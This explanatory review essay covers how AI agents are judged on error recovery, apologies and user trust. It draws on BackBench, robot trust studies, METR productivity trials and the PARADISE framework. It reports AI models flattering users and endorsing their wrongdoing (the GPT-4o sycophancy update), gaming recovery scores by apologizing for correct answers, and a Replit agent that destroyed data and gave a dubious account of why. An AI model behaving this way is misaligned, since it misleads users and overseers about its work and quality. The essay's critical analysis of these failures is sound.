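The result for comprehensiveness compares plans with equal ratings for success, side harms and everything else, so it doesn't mean that people want an agent to leave some of the damage unrepaired. Between two such plans, the more comprehensive one may have looked like more work. One participant chose the faster plan because the other was "mostly paperwork" and did not fix the problem immediately.

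Preferences also depended on the situation. People valued speed more when an agent was routing city traffic, and communication and autonomy more in mental health support.

Communication had no clear effect overall, but the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval includes values nearly as large as the effect of speed. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with SecondChance, where a repair fails if the agent never tells the customer about the error. Even if disclosure doesn't make a plan more popular, users need to know what happened to their data.

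### Agreement barely above chance

Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and they often disagreed. Li and colleagues report a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.15. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If kappa refers to the final choice, and people chose the first and second plans equally often, then $p_e$ is 0.5 and $p_o$ is 0.575. Two people would therefore have picked the same plan 57.5% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%.

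This limits how well any single score can reflect what individual users want. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the first plan in a pair. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (2q-1)^2\right].$$

If average agreement is 0.575, the average of $(2q-1)^2$ is 0.15. The best possible scoring system would always favor the plan that most people prefer, and it would match a random person's choice with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + |2q-1|)$. On average, this can't exceed

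$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{0.15}\right) \approx 0.69.$$

So even a perfect summary of majority opinion would go against the individual user's choice about three times in ten. With only 130 pairs, the ceiling is uncertain and could be as high as 78%.

Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but some of it could be noise, because the plans were hypothetical and many pairs may have been close calls. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help separate the two. If people often changed their answers, more careful ratings could raise the agreement. If they stuck to their answers, no rating method would produce a single score that suits everyone.

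In either case, an evaluator should keep the facts of a recovery separate from judgments of its quality. The leaked file is either still public or not, regardless of the user, but users can disagree about whether the agent should have spent another ten minutes preventing a second leak. A hospital and a games company could therefore reasonably weight the same results differently.

### BackBench

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a test of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop, each of which starts after an agent has caused harm. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's. In the example recovery they show, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. Other tasks involve lost data, malicious programs and financial harm.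 The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to complete a task. BackBench does not measure whether agents notice their own errors, because the agent is told that harm has occurred.

People watch videos of two recoveries from the same harm and choose the better one. The researchers convert these choices into ratings like those used in chess, rather than automatically scoring each recovery as a pass or fail.

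The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, in three ways. In the first, it attempted the recovery directly. In the other two, a language model wrote ten candidate plans and a second model picked one for the agent to carry out. The second model was either GPT-4.1, given the list of eight qualities, or a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on the 1,130 human judgments.

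| Method | Rating gain over the agent alone | How often people would prefer it to the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the eight qualities | 75 points | 61% |
| Model trained on human judgments | 120 points | 67% |

Some of the 120-point gain may come from planning ahead rather than from learned preferences, because the agent alone had no set of ten plans to choose from. The 45-point lead over GPT-4.1 is a fairer measure of the human judgments' value. It means people would prefer the trained model's recoveries about 56% of the time. Raters were also instructed to choose the faster agent if both achieved the same outcome, so the ratings reward speed.

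The gain is consistent with the low agreement between raters. A weak shared preference is enough for one method to win more often than it loses, even if many users would have chosen another.

### Three ways to say sorry

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) tested how a chatbot should apologize. In a preregistered experiment, 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made an error and a user named Alice pointed it out. They then chose between two apologies, which could be *rote* (just "I'm sorry"), *explanatory* (giving a cause) or *empathic* (acknowledging the effect on Alice). The same correct answer followed every apology.

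| Error | Most preferred | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory | Explanatory beat empathic, and both beat rote |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving | Empathic | Empathic beat both others |
| An invented research citation | Explanatory | None |

The chatbot explained the reservation error by saying it had not accounted for the time zone. For the career advice, it blamed stereotypes in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. The most common reason people gave for rejecting explanatory apologies was unnecessary information, followed by excuses or shifted blame. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short.

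Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether people would trust the chatbot to be right next time. People were more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented citation. But the researchers asked this about each type of error, not each type of apology, so the experiment doesn't show that a preferred apology restores more trust.

### Robots that fail again

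Studies of robots come closer to measuring recovery because they track trust before and after a failure. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. It told half the players "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. It came to help 30 seconds later in both cases, and the rest of the game was identical. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout:

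| Moment | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to soften the initial drop, but trust recovered almost completely by the end. On a longer questionnaire, though, the explanation made almost no difference. Scores fell by 6.35 points without it and 5.79 with it, although only the fall without it was statistically significant. The robot also had a good reason to refuse, so a true explanation could clear up the misunderstanding, but an agent that has deleted a file has no such explanation to offer.

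Actions, as well as words, can help restore trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes a study by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. This may not conflict with the stricter SecondChance rule, which requires the customer's consent before a correction. People may be happy for a robot to fix its own mistake immediately but still want a say before an agent changes their bank account.

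Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed three times, by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a failure, even if it only said that something might have gone wrong and asked them to fix it. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied. A repeated fault may be easier to predict and work around, but people could then become more comfortable with a robot that never improves.

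Verbal repair is less effective when errors continue. Webb and colleagues cite experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated people's trust several times and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored trust, possibly because the robot failed again before trust had time to recover. Promises are especially risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, but another in which a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure.

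### What people did next

Most of these studies recorded people's opinions, not whether they relied on the system again. Li and colleagues asked which repair people would want, and Ashktorab and colleagues asked which apology they preferred. Players in the firefighting game rated their trust, but they needed the robot to put out some of the fires, so their continued use of it was little evidence of trust. Opinions are a poor substitute for behavior because people's trust scores only partly predict whether they follow a system's advice.

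The forecasting experiments are an exception because participants' choice affected their pay. Webb and colleagues also describe a study by Robinette and colleagues in which people in a simulated emergency decided whether to follow a robot out of a building. Fewer people followed it when the attempt to repair trust came after the violation than when it came during the violation. This suggests that timing can affect behavior, but it doesn't show that the style of apology people like best leads them to rely on a system more, or at the right times.

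### Can a well-handled error beat no error?

Marketing researchers use the term *service recovery paradox* for cases where customers are more satisfied after a company fixes a problem very well than they would have been if nothing had gone wrong. For example, a guest who gets a better room after a hotel loses their booking may sometimes be happier than if the stay had gone as planned. *Service Recovery Paradox* (De Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) combined earlier studies and found the effect for satisfaction, but not for intention to buy again.

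Han and Ko's second experiment allows a similar comparison for AI. They gave 294 investors three rounds of financial advice. One group received good advice throughout. For the others, the advice in the second round led to a loss, and half of them then read an explanation of what had gone wrong. The table shows average trust out of 7:

| Group | First round | Third round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
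| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

Han and Ko emphasize that trust ended above its starting point in the group that read the explanation. However, trust rose slightly more in the group that saw no error, perhaps because people had grown used to the adviser by the third round. The test for the paradox is therefore to compare the two groups' final scores, and the no-error group's score was 0.13 higher. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.15 to 0.41, so the result shows no paradox, though it can't rule out a small one.

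It is also unclear how much the explanation helped. Han and Ko report a significantly stronger recovery between the second and third rounds for people who read it. Yet the two error groups started and finished at nearly the same level, so they must have differed mainly in the second round. Either the groups already differed before anyone read the explanation, or some people read it before giving their second rating.

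The scenarios were hypothetical and nobody lost any money. A user whose own savings had shrunk might be harder to win back.

### When should trust come back?

The main worry about trust repair is that an apology can restore trust without improving the system. A language model can easily generate a fluent apology for any error, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. In the firefighting game, the robot behaved identically in both groups, and the difference in how far trust recovered came from a single sentence.

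Restored trust can still be a good thing if people had lost too much of it. Suppose a user and an AI system disagree about a yes-or-no question, the AI is right with probability $a$, and the user follows it with probability $f$. If the user can't tell good advice from bad, the chance of a right answer is

$$fa + (1-f)(1-a).$$

An apology that raises $f$ by $\Delta$ changes this chance by $\Delta(2a-1)$. If the apology makes the user follow the AI 20 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 8 points when the AI is right in 70% of disagreements and falls by 4 points when it is right in 40%. The participants who rejected the better forecasting model would have earned more on average if an apology had led them to use it again. But an apology alone gives users no information about $a$, so they can't use it to judge whether they should follow the AI more often.

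Disclosing the cause of an error can give users a reason to check later answers. In the explanatory apology for the invented citation, the chatbot told Alice that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which gives her a reason to check the next citation too. The empathic apology acknowledged her wasted time but gave her no such reason. A useful disclosure may therefore lower trust, and an evaluator who scored it by how much trust it restored would penalize it for being informative.

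The reply depends on the disclosure being true. Webb and colleagues cite a robot experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best, which gives developers an incentive to blame such factors even when they didn't cause the failure. An agent's report of which records it changed, which it restored and what remains broken is more useful than its account of why it made the error, because users can check the report more easily. Jason Lemkin could test Replit's rollback himself, but he had no way to test the agent's claim that it had "panicked".

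Developers could also end up rewarding apologies for errors that never happened. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery score from 48.9% to 76.7% by instructing it to recover politely and warmly. Separate copies of the same model did the scoring, and no people took part. The researchers triggered each recovery by telling the chatbot "I don't think that is right", whether or not its answer was wrong. A chatbot could score well on such a test by apologizing for a correct answer and replacing it with a wrong one.

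A better experiment would vary the apology and the repair separately. After an error, the researchers would fix the system for half the participants and leave it unchanged for the rest, then give half of each group a disclosure that accurately described what had been done. If the disclosure worked, people would rely more on the repaired system and remain cautious about the other one. An apology that increased reliance on both systems equally would have restored trust without helping participants tell which system had been fixed.

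## Is higher trust a sign of a better system?

An apology can raise trust without any change to the system, so a high trust score can't prove that a system is good. There is still a reasonable case that it is useful evidence.

A system that people distrust does little good, however accurate it is. Suppose an office has 100 questions to answer and can choose between two assistants. The first is right 95% of the time, but the staff distrust it and ask it only 20 of the questions, so they get 19 right answers and one wrong one. The second is right 85% of the time, and the staff trust it with 80 questions, so they get 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The second does more good overall unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 4.5 times the benefit of a right one. It would probably be the better choice for restaurant recommendations, but not for drug doses.

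Users also run into failures that nobody thought to test for. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become fawning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* notes that OpenAI's evaluations before the release missed the problem. The company withdrew the update within days.

Trust that people build up over months of use should also reflect how the system has performed. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 90%. A user who checks $n$ answers from each will see an average gap of five percentage points, with a standard error of

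$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10}{n}} .$$

After 15 answers, the standard error is 9.6 points, so luck can easily hide the difference between the systems. After 400 answers, it is 1.9 points, and the better system will almost always look better. A regular user's opinion should therefore carry more weight than a first impression.

This calculation assumes that the user finds out which answers were wrong. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants' ratings did not get closer to the AI's performance over 15 cases. But only the researchers knew the right diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from. Among the kinds of introduction tested, only warnings about the AI's limitations reliably affected how closely ratings matched performance. One such limitation was that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

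### The errors users notice

Users who learn from experience will trust a worse system more if they notice a small enough share of its errors. If a system makes errors at a rate $e$ and users notice a share $v$ of them, users see an error rate of $ev$. A system that is wrong 10% of the time seems to be wrong 8% of the time if users notice 80% of its errors. A system that is wrong 15% of the time seems to be wrong only 6% of the time if users notice 40% of its errors.

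A developer can raise users' trust in a system by reducing its errors or by making them harder to notice, and you can't tell from a trust score which happened. The second can happen unintentionally if the developer trains a model on users' approval, because people tend to approve of wrong answers that they believe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several *reward signals*, which score a model's replies and make high-scoring kinds of reply more common. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery. The updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

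OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The same episode supports both sides, because users' ratings helped create the problem and then hide it, while their complaints helped expose it. This is partly because ratings are averaged. Suppose an update makes 98% of users slightly happier, raising their ratings by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, but makes the other 2% so much worse off that their ratings fall by three points. The average rises by about 0.04 points. A developer who watches only the average will release the update, while one who reads the complaints may find out what happened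 to the 2%.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually discover the error, as they do when code crashes, but much less when they never do. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologize to a friend may lose the friend and still think the advice was sound.

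### Agreement and trust

Experiments on this kind of advice provide the strongest evidence against trust as a measure of quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and then tested its effects on people.

The researchers gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts. Of these, 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Another 3,027 prompts were general requests for advice. Human replies to these endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The remaining 6,560 prompts described harmful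 or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

The rates for advice and for harmful acts include only replies that took an explicit position. The median model did so on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, less than a third. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. One of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. The other, with 801 people, varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the reply.

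In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. Half talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and half to a critical version, which was instructed to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

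The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on people's ratings. The two trust ratings use a scale from 0 to 7, and the others use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
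| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted it 8% to 9% more. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologizing. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for every rating in the table. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

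The imagined disputes are better evidence that people trusted the worse adviser than the live chat is, even though the live chat is the most realistic of the experiments. In the live chat, the critical version had to disapprove of everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, and those people would have been right to distrust it. In the imagined disputes, a Reddit crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong, though the crowd could have been mistaken. None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, so some of the difference in trust may be a penalty for criticism rather than a reward for flattery.

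Flattery has modest effects on trust. In the chatbot experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, trust differed by about 2.6 points on a seven-point scale between a chatbot that answered correctly and one that insisted the sky is brown. The scales are different, so comparing this gap with the effects of flattery is rough, but it suggests that flattery can't make a terrible system look excellent. It could still reverse the ranking of two good systems, and buyers most need a reliable measure when choosing between good systems.

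Participants also trusted the author's morals 1.09 points more when the label led them to believe that a person, rather than an AI, had written the same reply. But the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their minds. People can therefore report less trust in an adviser and still be just as open to its influence.

### Long answers and confidence

Users may also trust an answer more because of how it looks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each participant saw an AI's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with an explanation for each, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

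The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities that it assigned to possible answers. They used two measures. The *expected calibration error* sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| ,$$

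where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. If people are 90% confident on average in a group of answers, and 60% of them are right, that group has an error of 30 percentage points. The other measure, *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only a little better than by guessing, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Most of this information was missing from their explanations. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

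Another 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies were single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentences, and the statistical test moderately favored no difference.

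A product team could therefore raise its users' trust by making the model write more. But wording can also make trust more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with the explanation sounding unsure when confidence was low. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at spotting wrong answers. Their choices on the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer. When participants overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

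The models in this study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate or well calibrated current models are. But people's tendency to find longer explanations more convincing doesn't obviously depend on the model.

### Feeling faster

The participants in these experiments were mostly amateurs who were new to the system. Experts who use a tool for months on their own work might judge it more accurately. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for the evaluator METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years.

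The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. They measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1 ,$$

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, it had increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

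The programmers were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for each task had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. They misjudged only the difference that AI made. Even long experience can't correct this error if a programmer does each task once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

Believing that a tool makes you faster is not quite the same as trusting it, and people may value a tool for reasons other than speed. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to keep using it even if it was slower, but would not explain why they thought they were faster. They could also overrate the tool while distrusting individual outputs. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three-quarters said that they read every line it wrote.

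The slowdown itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the original programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

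Both estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. METR (2026) therefore thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

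The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become good, since people rarely give up paid work to keep a useless tool. They aren't proof, because the programmers in the 2025 trial were also convinced, mistakenly, that AI made them faster. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They may have known from the earlier trial how wrong such estimates can be, or the trial may have made them too skeptical.

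METR's latest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up the same program, and researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers only one task, but it measures what the newer model adds without relying on anyone's impression of it.

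Even users who are right that a tool makes them faster may not see all the problems it causes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised programmers' productivity in writing code. But colleagues then spent longer reviewing the code and sent more of it back, so the firms' output rose by less. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites similar data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains persisted while bugs and incidents grew several times faster. Other people often have to deal with the errors of a tool that the user trusts. Similarly, much of the harm from sycophantic advice falls on people other than the user, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

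### Trust in the trustworthy

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2013 TED talk that aiming for more trust as such makes no sense, and that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. She also argued that trust is specific to a task, so one can trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school bus. People need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand to place trust well.

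On this view, a general trust score has two faults. A higher score counts as an improvement even when the added trust is misplaced, and the score averages over tasks that call for different levels of trust. A user who trusts a model's code but distrusts its medical advice may be right about both, but would get a middling score.

Researchers have begun to measure what O'Neill described as an ideal by comparing people's confidence with a system's accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Before that, a defender of trust scores could fairly have replied that she had not offered a measurement. Her account also explains why longer explanations failed, since a paragraph of physics is evidence only for a reader who can check it. O'Neill's example of good evidence is a shop that lets customers return what they buy, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to them. An agent that can undo its work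 on request gives its users similar evidence, but only if the undo function works and they know about it.

A different objection is that nobody can trust a machine at all. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbors could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never taken responsibility for their clocks. Mark Ryan applied this kind of distinction to AI in his 2020 article *In AI We Trust*, arguing that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it, because it has no emotions and can't bear responsibility for what it does.

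This dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which doesn't require the system to have feelings or duties. People clearly have such attitudes, and researchers can measure them whether or not a philosopher would call them trust. People can also trust the company behind a system in the full sense. When Jason Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, he was writing about a firm that had made promises to its customers and could be held to them.

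But the objection makes some trust scores weaker evidence of quality. Cheng and colleagues measured moral trust by asking whether the AI has integrity, is genuine and has goodwill. If Ryan is right, a high rating on those items is a mistake for any AI system, and a product that raises the rating encourages a false belief. Flattery raised these ratings, which is worrying even if Ryan is wrong. Evaluators have good reason to leave these ratings out of any measure of quality and, if they record them at all, to treat them as a possible warning.

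### When there is no right answer

O'Neill's objection leads back to Lee and See's target of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches performance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this target is also too narrow. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well placed in that the recommendation was correct, but the tool had answered the wrong question. It might have been better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

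Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a *large-world* problem, some of these are unknown or unknowable. Matching trust to performance requires someone to judge whether the AI was right, which is often impossible in a large world. It also requires a fixed standard, but an AI can change what its users believe and want.

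The sycophancy experiments illustrate that last point. People who had talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they had been in the right. If a researcher had then asked them whether the AI's judgment was accurate, they would probably have said yes, because the AI had helped form the opinion they were judging it by.

Benk and Sokol propose that evaluators consider whether the AI helped the person pick a sensible way of deciding and work out what mattered, not only the choice itself. They acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after the injury, however sound the reasoning was. They also consider the reply that better mathematics would solve the problem, such as the framework in which Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker. They answer that such a framework works only once someone has settled what the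 options and goals are.

That answer is right, but it limits the use of matched trust more than it refutes the idea. Many tasks that companies give to agents are small-world in the relevant sense. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a refund went to the right customer, or whether the Replit rollback could restore the database. Benk and Sokol accept this, and write that they object to the general use of trust calibration, not to trust as such.

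Large-world advice can also be tested. No one can say for certain who was right in a quarrel between friends, but Cheng and colleagues could check whether each reply considered the other person's point of view, and sycophantic replies did so less often. An evaluator could likewise check whether the hiking tool asked about the weather. Checks like these measure the quality of the advice directly, regardless of whether the user trusted it.

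### Raw trust, matched trust or reliance alone?

Consider three imaginary systems whose users have estimated how often they are right:

| System | Answers that are right | Users' average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| B | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| C | 60% | 61% | 1 point |

B ranks first on raw trust, although A is more accurate and B's users are more likely to be misled by its errors. Flattery and long explanations can produce this pattern, so raw trust is not a sound measure of quality. A rise in trust is a good sign only when there is also evidence that the system is trustworthy, and an evaluator who has that evidence no longer needs the trust score to rank systems.

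How closely trust matches accuracy is a better measure than trust alone, but the gap between them is smallest for C, the least accurate of the three systems. A poor system can have no gap if its users know how poor it is. The gap therefore measures how well a product lets people judge it, and an evaluator has to consider it alongside the product's accuracy. Trust also has to match accuracy on individual answers. Someone who is 90% confident in every answer from A has no gap on average, but can't tell which tenth of the answers to check. A measure such as AUC would show this, because that person's confidence would distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

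The remaining option is to ignore attitudes and record only how much people rely on the system. This measures what people do with an output, which is where harm comes from, and it avoids the argument about whether it makes sense to talk about trusting a machine. But more reliance, like more trust, is better only if the system is right. People may also rely on a system because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative.

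So trust should be judged by how well it matches the system's performance. For decisions that someone can check, the best measure of this match is appropriate reliance, because it directly captures the consequences of people's judgment. Matched confidence is a useful substitute when people haven't acted yet, or when a user hands an agent a whole task and makes few separate decisions to score. Neither measure works well for advice with no right answer, so evaluators have to examine the advice itself.

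Raw trust is still useful as a warning sign. If regular users lose trust in a product whose test scores haven't changed, they may have found a problem the tests miss. If trust jumps after an update that made the system no more accurate, the developer should find out why before releasing it to everyone.

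## How can capability, recovery and trust be combined in one evaluation?

A buyer who measures all three properties gets a task score, a recovery rate and a measure of how well people rely on each system. If one system leads on all three, the choice is easy. Otherwise the buyer has to decide how much of one property to give up for another.

### Weights from user satisfaction

Researchers building spoken dialogue systems faced this problem in the 1990s. Danieli and Gerbino compared two systems that gave train times. A cautious system asked callers to confirm each detail ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while a quick one included what it had understood in its next question. The cautious system completed more calls correctly, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the comparison gave no way to decide whether correct completion or shorter conversations mattered more.

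Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction to settle it. They define performance as task success minus weighted costs:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i).$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how often the details exchanged in a call, such as the departure city, match the ones the caller had to convey or find out. It uses the same correction for chance as the kappa for agreement between raters. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. The function $\mathcal{N}$ converts each quantity to standard deviations from its average,

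$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x},$$

so that quantities in different units can share a formula.

To find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$, an evaluator has people use the systems and fill in a satisfaction survey, then runs a linear regression to see which weights best predict their answers. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 callers, which gives

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs}).$$

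The cautious system is 0.24 standard deviations above average for success but 0.69 above average for repairs, so its performance score is $0.40 \times 0.24 - 0.78 \times 0.69 = -0.44$. The quick system scores higher, at +0.44, although it gets fewer details right. The formula omits the number of utterances because it correlated with repairs at 0.91, so the omission doesn't mean that callers enjoy long calls.

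Unlike the recovery tests, PARADISE counts repairs against a system. An uncorrected misunderstanding lowers $\kappa$, and a corrected one adds to the repair count. Making easy errors and fixing them therefore can't improve a system's PARADISE score, though it can raise a recovery rate.

Once an evaluator has the weights, the formula predicts satisfaction from call records without another survey. But satisfaction is not the same as quality. People answer the survey at the end of the call, before they go to the station, so a caller with the wrong departure time may be perfectly happy. If unnoticed errors don't affect ratings, the regression gives them no weight, and a developer who optimizes the formula has no reason to fix them. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and made it more sycophantic.

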